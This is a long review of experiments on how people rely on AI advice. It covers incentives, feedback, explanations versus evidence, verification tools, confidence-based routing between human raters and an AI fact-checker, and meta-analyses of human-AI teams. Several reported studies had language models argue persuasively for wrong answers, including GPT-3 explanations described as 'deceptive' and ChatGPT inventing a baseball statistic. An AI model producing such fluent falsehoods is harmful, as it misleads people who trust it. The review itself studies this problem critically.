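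Some participants in Studies 2, 3 and 4 by Marcoccia and colleagues earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The payments had the following effects on participants with AI:

| | Advice requested (of 6 questions) | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 5.4 → 4.9 | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% |
| Study 3 | 5.3 → 4.5 | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% |
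| Study 4 | displayed automatically | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% |

Participants in Study 4 could not avoid the advice, so their improvement suggests that they rejected more of the answers they saw. (In the data, payment helped only when AI was available, although one sentence in the paper has this reversed.) Some participants may have looked up the answers elsewhere, which the researchers didn't record. But if payment had generally led people to do that, it should also have improved the answers of people without AI, and in Studies 3 and 4 it did not.

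When money was at stake, people with AI still declined to answer far less often than people without it, who declined 21% of the questions in Study 2, 41% in Study 3 and 39% in Study 4. Confidence may explain the difference, because penalties make people hold back when they feel unsure, and the AI left few people feeling unsure. Under these payment rules, answering pays off only for someone more than 50% sure, and participants with AI in Study 2 had an average confidence of 73.5 even when errors cost them money.

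Participants' confidence lost them money under these rules. The average participant in Study 4 lost about 39 cents over the six questions with AI and about 4 cents without it, but would have lost nothing by declining every question.

Paying people for accuracy doesn't always help. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, it made no significant difference to the radiologists, perhaps because, as professionals, they were already trying hard. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) notes that bonuses don't consistently improve performance and that their effect on decisions made with AI advice has been little studied.

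In an experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave about half of them $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and accepted its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%). Improvement in both rates is unusual, because most measures that reduce over-reliance also make people reject more good advice.

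Much of the benefit may have come from people thinking harder. Payment and feedback raised accuracy by 22 percentage points (from 42.4% to 64.2%) on the one puzzle each participant solved without the chatbot, but by only 15 points (from 30.7% to 45.5%) on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. The experiment cannot separate the effects of payment and feedback.

Jones and colleagues tested the effect of feedback separately. Their participants discussed a series of questions with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for particular answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted the answers of a consistently right model 67% of the time and those of a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants did not learn to prefer the right model.

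The model could still persuade people after feedback had shown them that it was wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the final conversation was about a question on which the participant felt unsure. By then, some participants had seen the model argue for four wrong answers in a row and had learned the correct answer each time, but it still persuaded them 61% of the time.

Time pressure made Shaw and Nave's participants less accurate, but there is little sign that it made them more likely to follow wrong advice. In an experiment with 485 people, when participants opened the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, those with 30 seconds per puzzle followed it 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with no time limit.

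Shaw and Nave also conclude that a correct chatbot reduces the effect of time pressure, but their pooled results show no such reduction. When they combined their experiments and included everyone, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both on puzzles where the chatbot was right and on puzzles without it. When the chatbot was right, the time limit lowered frequent users' accuracy by about 9 points, while people who hardly used it lost about 17 points overall. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so this difference could be a selection effect.

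### Do planted errors exaggerate the harm?

AI systems are right far more often on ordinary questions than they were in these experiments, so the results may make relying on AI look worse than it is. The film questions are an extreme case even for current models. Marcoccia and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on them. All three models failed the question about Monica's vehicle but often answered the others correctly.

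Shaw and Nave's results show that an AI system doesn't have to be very accurate to help people who do badly alone. If their chatbot were right on a share *p* of the puzzles and people responded to it as they did in the first experiment, the percentage of puzzles they solved would be

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*)

When *p* is above about 0.36, this is higher than the 45.8% that people solved alone. If the chatbot were right only half the time, people would solve about 51%.

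Rejecting advice from a mostly accurate AI can also do more harm than following it. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, the AI was right on 75% of trials, and people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

Marcoccia and colleagues reply that they wanted to isolate how people behave when an unreliable answer is available, not to estimate how accurate AI is. They expect the same behaviour on any subject where an AI system readily gives confident answers. They concede that judgment suspension might not fall as much if the answers were usually correct.

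Judgment suspension would probably also fall if the AI were usually correct, at least at first, because the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people without feedback are bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. But most of the people who stopped saying "I don't know" would then give a correct answer instead, so a fall in judgment suspension is not harmful in itself.

An AI system's high average accuracy is less reassuring on questions that are hard for it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes tests in which the AI's errors occurred naturally. The model was wrong on 76 of 122 items where it had low confidence, and people who directly saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. Independent human judgment would have been most useful on these items.

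A good record may also make a model's remaining errors more persuasive. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 96% of participants who were unsure of the answer accepted a false one from a model that had been right four times in a row, compared with 71% for a model that had been right half the time. These figures are imprecise because the groups had only 24 and 21 people. The more accurate model would still mislead people much less often overall. If it were wrong on 5% of the questions people were unsure about, it would mislead them on about 5 in 100, while a model that was wrong on half of them would mislead people on about 36.

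## Explanations or evidence: what helps people notice a wrong AI verdict

Most people who saw a wrong AI answer to a film question or a puzzle adopted it. They might have rejected it more often if the AI had given them something to judge it by, such as an explanation (its reasons for the verdict) or evidence (passages and documents that bear on the claim). Search engines and chatbots now often show both together, which makes it hard to tell which one helps.

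### ChatGPT's reasons and passages from Wikipedia

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared explanations and evidence by asking 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each. Half of the claims were true. The claims came from a dataset whose contributors had used Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and the planet has more than 13 moons.

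The researchers put 16 people in each of five groups. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search program found on Wikipedia, about 1,900 words. A third saw a short explanation in which ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) gave a verdict based on the same paragraphs. A fourth saw both the explanation and the paragraphs, and a fifth saw two ChatGPT arguments, one for the claim and one against it.

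ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. The table sorts everyone's answers by whether ChatGPT was right, including the answers of people who never saw its verdict. The last two overall figures are estimates based on the other columns.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
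| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% | about 77% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | about 69% |

People did equally well overall with ChatGPT's explanations and with passages, but the explanations were faster, taking 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 minutes for the passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, however, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help.

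Partly because people spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, Si and colleagues conclude that people tended to trust most of them. But their figures suggest that people noticed some of the errors. Every claim is either true or false, so people who answered incorrectly when ChatGPT was wrong were agreeing with it. People who read the explanations agreed with 87% of its correct verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones. People who saw only the claims happened to agree with 61% and 51%, respectively. The explanations therefore raised agreement by 26 percentage points when ChatGPT was right and by 14 when it was wrong.

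When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason they gave (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false the claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A better model would presumably contradict itself less often, so its remaining errors might be harder to spot.

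Whether explanations or passages serve people better depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right on a share *p* of the claims and people respond as they did here, explanations give the higher accuracy when

87*p* + 35(1 − *p*) > 79*p* + 54(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above about 0.70. GPT-3.5 cleared this bar with the Wikipedia passages to draw on, but without them it was right on only 59.5% of the claims. With groups of 16 people, the threshold itself is very rough.

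The retrieved passages contained everything needed to settle a claim in only 81.5% of cases. ChatGPT was right on 80% of those claims and 68% of the others, and people given the passages also did worse on the others. A poor search therefore tends to weaken both the explanation and the evidence, so the evidence may be least useful when the verdict is most likely to be wrong.

### Two arguments instead of one verdict

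When ChatGPT's ordinary explanation of a claim was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against the claim were right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw the ordinary explanation. But when the ordinary explanation was right, people who saw both arguments did worse, at 73% compared with 87%. Since the ordinary explanation was usually right, seeing both arguments probably made people a little less accurate overall.

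Participants said they most often (42% of the time) decided by which argument was more convincing. In another 27% of cases, both arguments reached the same answer because ChatGPT had not argued for the wrong side as the researchers asked. When it did argue for the wrong side, it sometimes invented a fact. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third on the all-time list for wins. The argument against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, while the argument for it repeated that he was third. A reader who knows nothing about baseball cannot tell from the two arguments which ranking is correct.

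The two arguments may have reduced over-reliance because they came without an overall verdict. People who saw only the passages had no verdict either, and they did about as well when ChatGPT was wrong (54%). Adding the passages to an explanation that contained a verdict helped much less. Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong rose from 35% to 43%, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15), although the paper's introduction describes the reduction in over-reliance as significant. These participants spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the passages but still seem to have been somewhat influenced by the wrong verdict.

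### Wrong labels with and without reasons

No group in the experiment by Si and colleagues saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so the results cannot show whether the reasons themselves did harm. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) compared verdicts with and without explanations in a study of 589 Americans. Each participant rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise the rating. The researchers randomly assigned people to see either a bare label ("This is true" or "This is false") or a label followed by an explanation. About half of the feedback was wrong.

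The researchers produced the wrong explanations by having GPT-3 complete the sentence "This is TRUE because…" for false headlines and "This is FALSE because…" for true ones. They call these explanations deceptive, although the model did not intend to deceive anyone. To support a false headline that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", GPT-3 described a nationwide bus tour called "Abortion Without Apology", with a stop in Raleigh. The researchers ranked the explanations and discarded the weaker ones, so the experiment shows the effect of fairly good explanations.

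A wrong label by itself raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a wrong explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively, a little over 40% in each case. An AI system that gave wrong labels without explanations would therefore still do more than two thirds of the harm.

Danry and colleagues also found that wrong explanations changed people's ratings more than correct ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that wrong explanations, like fake news, may be more novel and emotional. A simpler reason is that the rating scale leaves more room for change when the feedback is wrong. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards "definitely true" but three points towards "definitely false". The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it is weaker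 evidence than the comparison with bare labels, which doesn't have this problem with the scale.

Some of the explanations were logically valid, meaning that their reasons, if true, would establish the verdict. Others only appeared to support it. The bus tour explanation seems invalid, because even a real tour would not show that anyone had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". Participants found the invalid explanations less credible, which weakened the effect of the wrong verdicts. The researchers recommend teaching people to spot faulty logic.

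That recommendation goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Each headline had only one wrong explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines, and some headlines may have been easier to doubt. Logic also doesn't protect people against invented facts. ChatGPT's argument about Torre, for example, would have been sound if he really had ranked third. Participants who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were also not significantly less affected by wrong feedback, with or without explanations.

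*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, covers the same groups who judged headlines (289 people with bare labels and 300 with explanations) and another group who judged trivia. The trivia results deserve some caution because the paper gives "The black box in a plane is black" as an example of a true statement. It presents the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange.

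More detail may make an explanation more persuasive. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 people classified news articles as left, centre or right, before and after seeing GPT-4's classification with either a brief or a detailed explanation. The odds that people changed their answer were about three times as high with the detailed explanation. For instance, if 10% of answers changed after a brief explanation, 25% would change after a detailed one. People also became more confident, whether or not GPT-4's classification matched the publisher's usual leaning.

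This experiment is about persuasion more than over-reliance, because an article's political leaning is partly a matter of opinion. A left-leaning newspaper can publish a neutral article, so someone who disagrees with the publisher's label is not necessarily wrong. Some of the extra confidence may also come from considering an article twice.

### Evidence one click away

Explanations did no detectable harm in a fact-checking experiment where people could easily look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and they could click to open, on the same page, two documents the model had based its verdict on. They then chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. The model was wrong about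 half of the claims.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, or no explanation:

| | Used a correct prediction | Used a wrong prediction | Opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

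The differences in the first two columns could be due to chance, but the difference in document reading is too large for that. Since the researchers assigned the explanations at random, it shows that explanations made people check the documents less. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so people who read fewer of them may have missed little. That would explain why checking less did not make them noticeably more likely to accept wrong predictions.

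Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the explanation in 52%. They reported using the AI's verdict, its stated certainty and their own knowledge less often than either. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. People seldom relied on wrong predictions, perhaps partly because the "do more research" button let them avoid a prediction without deciding that it was wrong. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, by contrast, people who rejected ChatGPT's verdict had to choose the opposite answer.

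People were twice as likely to use a correct prediction as a wrong one. The AI's stated certainty cannot explain this, because the researchers chose claims for which the model was equally likely to be right at high and low certainty. Certainty did influence participants, who used 63% of the high-certainty predictions and 47% of the low-certainty ones, but they must have recognised wrong predictions in some other way, probably from the documents and explanations. However, the study used only eight claims, and the four wrong verdicts may just have been easy to doubt.

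In their first trial sessions, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true or false and set no time limit. People often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and reasons, so the researchers instead asked whether they would use the AI's prediction, and limited them to five minutes per claim. People who have the relevant documents and plenty of time may not need an AI's verdict.

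Outside such an experiment, few people open the sources. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 10–28% of participants clicked on links that accompanied an AI answer, and only about 7% did so for health questions. Placing the documents on the same page makes them easier to read. But the experiment's participants were also paid to evaluate claims, so the same layout would probably draw fewer readers on a news site.

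Evidence can mislead people too. The researchers withheld the names of the sources and told participants to assume that the documents were reasonably reliable. Many complained about the missing names and tried to guess each document's reliability from its style. Some took the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability. A false claim with a precise percentage could mislead such readers, just as a fluent explanation could.

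People who trusted the AI system more tended to rely more on its explanations (r = .26) and less on the evidence (r = −.29). Both correlations are modest, and the causation may run in either direction, since reading a document that contradicts the AI can reduce people's trust in it.

### Advice and checks that people must ask for

If people don't check a verdict unprompted, a system's design can push them to think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing, in a task about healthy food choices. All three restricted access to the AI's recommendation, for instance by showing it only on request. People over-relied on the AI significantly less with these designs than when they simply saw its recommendation with an explanation.

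People also found these designs more mentally demanding and liked them less. They tended to prefer and trust the systems with which they performed worse. The designs were meant to make people think hard about a verdict, but they mainly helped those with a high "need for cognition", psychologists' term for enjoying effortful thinking. People who would rather not think hard gained the least, which is a problem for anyone hoping to protect the public at large.

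Restricting advice may also make people miss good advice, as happened when the veterinary radiologists judged first. Making people ask for advice protects them very little if they nearly always ask, as they did in the film experiments.

A related idea is to add a button for verifying the AI's answer. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 people who thought they were trying out an AI health assistant. Each participant asked one question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some participants got a more conversational assistant than others. The assistant also came with either no means of verification, a small warning icon, a verification button that people had to press before continuing, or an optional button that showed whether evidence supported the answer.

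People trusted the more conversational assistant more, even when its answer was absurd. The researchers attribute this to conversation weakening the usual belief that machines are mechanical and lack human judgment. The warning icon alone did not lower trust. According to the university's news report, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), trust fell only among people who pressed a verification button, and nearly half of those given the choice pressed it.

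Part of the reported fall in trust could be a selection effect, because McVerry doesn't separate participants who had to press the button from those who chose to. Those who chose to press it may already have doubted the answer. If participants were randomly assigned to versions of the assistant, as is normal in such an experiment, a fair comparison would be between the group that had to press the button and the group that had no button.

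A fair test of the optional button would compare everyone who had it, including those who ignored it, with everyone who had no button. The headline readers who opened the most ChatGPT fact checks seem to have been more gullible to begin with, so we cannot assume that sceptics are the ones who check.

All of the health assistant's answers in Liao and Sundar's experiment contained misinformation, so it could not measure how well people told true answers from false ones. A button that showed the evidence for a correct answer might raise people's trust in it, which would be just as useful as lowering their trust in a wrong one. Testing this would have required some true answers.

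### When a check is worth the effort

People can judge whether an explanation sounds right without finding out whether the claim is true, so a fluent explanation can lead them to skip checking. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, many participants wrote that ChatGPT's explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, but some of those quotations were wrong. Others wrote that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Readers who are given a passage without a verdict have to compare it with the claim themselves to get an answer.

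Vasconcelos and colleagues challenged the general pessimism about explanations in 2023. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, so explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier. Fok and Weld's maze is the ideal case, because anyone can check the AI's path by tracing it. An explanation of a factual claim is almost as easy to check when it quotes the decisive sentence and the reader can see that sentence in its source.

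This account is consistent with some of the difference between the experiments. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the explanations pointed to particular parts of two documents that people could open with a click, and they did not increase the use of wrong predictions. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, the explanations came with no source to look at, and they made wrong labels more persuasive. But the two experiments also differed in many other ways, including the model, the claims and what people had to decide.

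The results from the group that saw both explanations and passages are harder for the theory to explain. ChatGPT's explanations to this group cited the passages they relied on, and the researchers highlighted keywords, but people still accepted more than half of the wrong verdicts. Perhaps ten paragraphs were too many to check easily, even with citations.

Checking took these participants a lot of time and improved their accuracy little. Adding the passages to the explanation raised accuracy by 8 points on the 22% of claims that ChatGPT got wrong and not at all on the rest, which is about one more correct answer in 57 claims. At an extra 1.7 minutes per claim, each additional correct answer took more than an hour and a half of reading. The gain was not statistically significant, so it may not be real. Skipping the passages is reasonable for someone idly wondering about Neptune's moons, but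 not for someone deciding between ginger and chemotherapy.

Si and colleagues suggest that a system could show its explanation when it is likely to be right and only the source passages when it is likely to be wrong. If the system could always identify its wrong verdicts, people would judge about 80% of the claims correctly, based on the figures above (0.78 × 87 + 0.22 × 54). However, such a system could simply correct those verdicts. In practice it would have only a rough estimate of its reliability, like the ratings that helped physicians notice errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses, and the scheme would fail on the wrong verdicts that it rated most likely to be right.

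## Human raters checking facts with an AI assistant

An AI system can use an estimate of its own reliability to judge only the claims it is sure about and leave the rest to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this arrangement in *Human-AI Complementarity* and got more accurate verdicts than people or the AI alone. They also tested which parts of the AI's work help people judge the claims it is unsure about.

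### The sentences, the raters and the AI

The raters judged 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence states that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority's label as correct. They left out any sentence that one of the three thought contained nothing to check.

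The raters whose accuracy the researchers measured had no such training. The researchers recruited 475 of them on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and screened them only for general competence. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. Raters could search the web, and they could answer that they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, but the researchers counted that answer as a mistake.

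The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on examples written by human fact-checkers. It split a sentence into separate factual claims, searched the web for evidence for and against each one, selected quotations, and explained what they implied. It then gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence, which counted as inaccurate if any claim was false.

The AI did this 50 times for each sentence. The researchers discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33, and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining outputs with that verdict. For example, the verdict is "accurate" whether 30 or 19 of 33 outputs are "accurate", but the confidence is 0.91 in the first case and 0.58 in the second.

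### Dividing the sentences by confidence

The researchers kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62. Otherwise they used the majority verdict of the human raters, who had not seen the AI's answer. The figures in the first row follow by arithmetic from the others:

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI correct | Human majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
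| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The combination was right on 89.3% of the sentences, significantly more than the AI alone. Individual raters were right on 75.1%. (The paper's appendix gives the human majority's overall accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, which would raise the 82% to 87%.) People were less accurate on the sentences where the AI's confidence was low, but the AI's accuracy fell much further.

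The rule can help even if people are no better on the AI's difficult cases than on any others. Take the earlier example of 100 claims, of which a person gets 60 right and an AI gets 80. Suppose the AI is unsure about 20 claims and right on only 8 of them, but right on 72 of the other 80. If the person judges the 20 uncertain claims and gets 12 right, the total is

72 + 12 = 84

which is four more than the AI manages alone. If the AI's confidence had nothing to do with its accuracy, it would have been right on 16 of those 20 claims, and handing them over would have lowered the total to 76. Handing over too many claims also does harm. If the AI is right on 15 of the next 20 claims and the person on only 12, passing those on as well loses three correct answers.

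In the actual experiment, the rule produced about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone. The 280 uncertain sentences needed about 1,540 human ratings, or roughly 50 for each additional correct verdict. At the raters' average pace, 50 ratings take about two hours, and these probably took longer because the sentences were harder than average.

The rule also left more than half of the AI's mistakes unreviewed. By the figures above, the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, but only 111 of these were among the 280 that people judged. The AI was confident about the other 125, so the rule kept its verdicts.

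The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave nearly the best results on these same sentences, so the results probably overstate slightly how well the rule works. When people rated the sentences again in a later round, the rule with the same threshold still did better than the AI alone. However, the sentences and the AI's verdicts had not changed, so this doesn't show that 0.62 would work on new sentences.

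Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, propose choosing the threshold before deployment by having experts check a sample of the AI's answers. Their method limits the error rate among answers the organisation releases without human review. The threshold has to be set cautiously when experts have checked few answers. In a test on financial questions, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as expert checks accumulated, while the error rate stayed around 1.20%.

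### Which parts of the AI's work helped

The AI was less accurate than the raters on the 280 uncertain sentences, so its help could easily have made their judgments worse. Jain and colleagues compared ten groups with an average of 72 raters each. One group worked alone. The others saw different parts of the AI's output, which could include its search results, the quotations it selected as evidence, its reasoning about each claim, its verdict, and its confidence. One group saw two full outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts.

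The table shows how accurate individual raters were, with "higher" and "lower" marking statistically significant differences from raters who worked alone:

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
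| Evidence and reasoning | higher | no clear change |
| Verdict | higher | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | higher | lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% (higher) | about 45% (lower) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% (higher) | lower |
| Two outputs with opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% is an estimate from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.

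Only the search results with evidence significantly improved overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but did about as much harm when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

The fuller display probably led to over-reliance because it gave raters a conclusion and an argument for it, while quotations alone left them to reach their own conclusion. Quotations could also help when the AI's verdict was wrong, because the AI may sometimes have found the right passage but misread it. This agrees with the experiment by Si and colleagues, in which Wikipedia passages alone did not make people worse at judging the claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

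The way the researchers chose which AI output to show raters may have made the problem worse. Among the outputs that agreed with the AI's majority verdict, they showed the one that a model trained to predict human preferences scored highest. When the verdict was wrong, raters therefore saw an especially appealing argument for it.

Raters over-relied on the AI even though the display warned them that its output could be misleading and its verdict incorrect. Showing the AI's confidence, which was never above 62% on these sentences, didn't prevent this either. Low confidence wasn't enough of a reason to ignore the AI, because someone who knows nothing about a claim should still follow a verdict that is 60% likely to be right. The raters also needed to know that they were more accurate than the AI, but nobody had told them that they were right 67% of the time by themselves.

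The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three versions tested, and raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. By contrast, in the film and puzzle experiments, people who could earn money for being right rejected more of the AI's wrong answers.

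The two opposing arguments may have failed because raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest version, and because the AI had no training in arguing for both sides. Raters who saw only the search results took longer than any other group and gained nothing, so someone or something has to pick out the relevant passages.

### Evidence or practice?

The researchers repeated the version with search results and evidence, using 264 raters to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised the combination's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

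Much of this two-point gain may have come from practice. The 89.3% figure was based on first-round ratings, while the people who saw the evidence could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, individual raters without assistance were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. The combination then reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with the evidence, so the evidence made almost no difference.

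The best sign that evidence helps therefore comes from the groups that worked at the same time, where it raised accuracy by six points. Evidence seems to help inexperienced raters more than practised ones. The fullest display lowered practised raters' overall accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

### Other tasks and newer models

Rishub Jain also led two follow-ups on a wider range of tasks, which found little or no gain from dividing cases by confidence. Neither is a fully independent test. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used GPT-5-mini on a mixture of tasks, including factual questions, logic puzzles and spotting deception. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used Claude Sonnet and Gemini on 3,957 items, from cultural knowledge to unsafe plans by AI agents. The table compares the results, using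 the figures for Sonnet from the latter study:

| | Jain and colleagues | *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority alone | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Divided by confidence | 89.3% | 69.3% | 0.3 points below the better of the two, on average |
| Perfect choice between the two | – | about 78% | 78.0% |

The last row shows the accuracy of a rule that always chose the correct answer when either people or the AI had it. In both follow-ups, people were right often enough when the AI was wrong that such a rule would be a large improvement, but the actual rules couldn't identify those cases.

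With GPT-5-mini, the improvement was only 0.4 points, and the study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items. The best rules still assigned 93–99% of items to the AI, because its confidence did not reliably show where people would do better. On the tasks that involved spotting deception, its confidence distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

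Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. For each combination, they took the rule that did best on the test items, which should have made the rules look better than they were. Even so, the rules scored an average of 0.3 points below the better source, whether that was people or the AI. This is discouraging, but the comparison is demanding, since an organisation may not know in advance which source will do better on a new task.

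A rule for handing items from the AI to people improves accuracy only if people correct more of the AI's wrong answers than they replace right answers with wrong ones. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, but Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5%. Handing over items indiscriminately would therefore lower accuracy. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the correct answer 73% of the time, and Gemini's 68%. This is better than chance, but was not enough to improve accuracy consistently.

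The follow-ups also found over-reliance when people saw the AI's suggestions. In one version of the assistance that Shi and colleagues tested, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, with a reason for each. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, the human majority was right 36.7% of the time when people worked alone and 20.6% when they saw the suggestions. In another version, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers. The human majority's accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the items that the models got right, people became more accurate, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 points with Gemini.

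These comparisons can't be treated as randomised experiments, because the records don't show whether the researchers assigned people to the versions at random. The assistants also lacked web search, which may help explain why the three suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of questions that require searching.

The two follow-ups cast doubt on confidence as a general way of dividing cases. Neither tested showing people quotations without a verdict, the display that had worked best for Jain and colleagues, so they don't cast doubt on its value.

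### The average result of combining people and AI

People working with AI do not usually outperform both people alone and AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences between averages in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). Combinations of humans and AI did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

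The baseline is slightly generous to working alone. Choosing the better of two measured scores after an experiment tends to pick the one that had more luck. But this is unlikely to explain the large difference between kinds of experiment:

| | Combination against the better of the two (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |
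| Humans better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than humans alone | −0.54 |

Judging whether a claim is true is a decision, and about 85% of the results concerned decisions. The gain for creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creating and deciding is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, since a person can supply the idea and leave routine details to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice.

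Two tasks from one earlier experiment show why it matters whether people or the AI are better at a task. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People alone were right on 55% of hotel reviews, and with the AI they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. People alone were right on 81% of bird pictures, and with the AI they reached 90%, more than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. Another reason may be that people tend to keep their own answers, which reduces their accuracy a little when they are usually right and a lot when the AI is usually right.

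Only three of the 106 experiments divided a task into parts beforehand and assigned each part to either people or AI. In those three, the combination did better on average (*g* = 0.22), but with so few experiments this could easily be due to chance.

Results with newer AI systems are similar overall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers in an update on generative AI. Human-AI combinations again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). Only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison. Results were better when the human and the AI divided the work, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too. AI agents carried out the review, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work.

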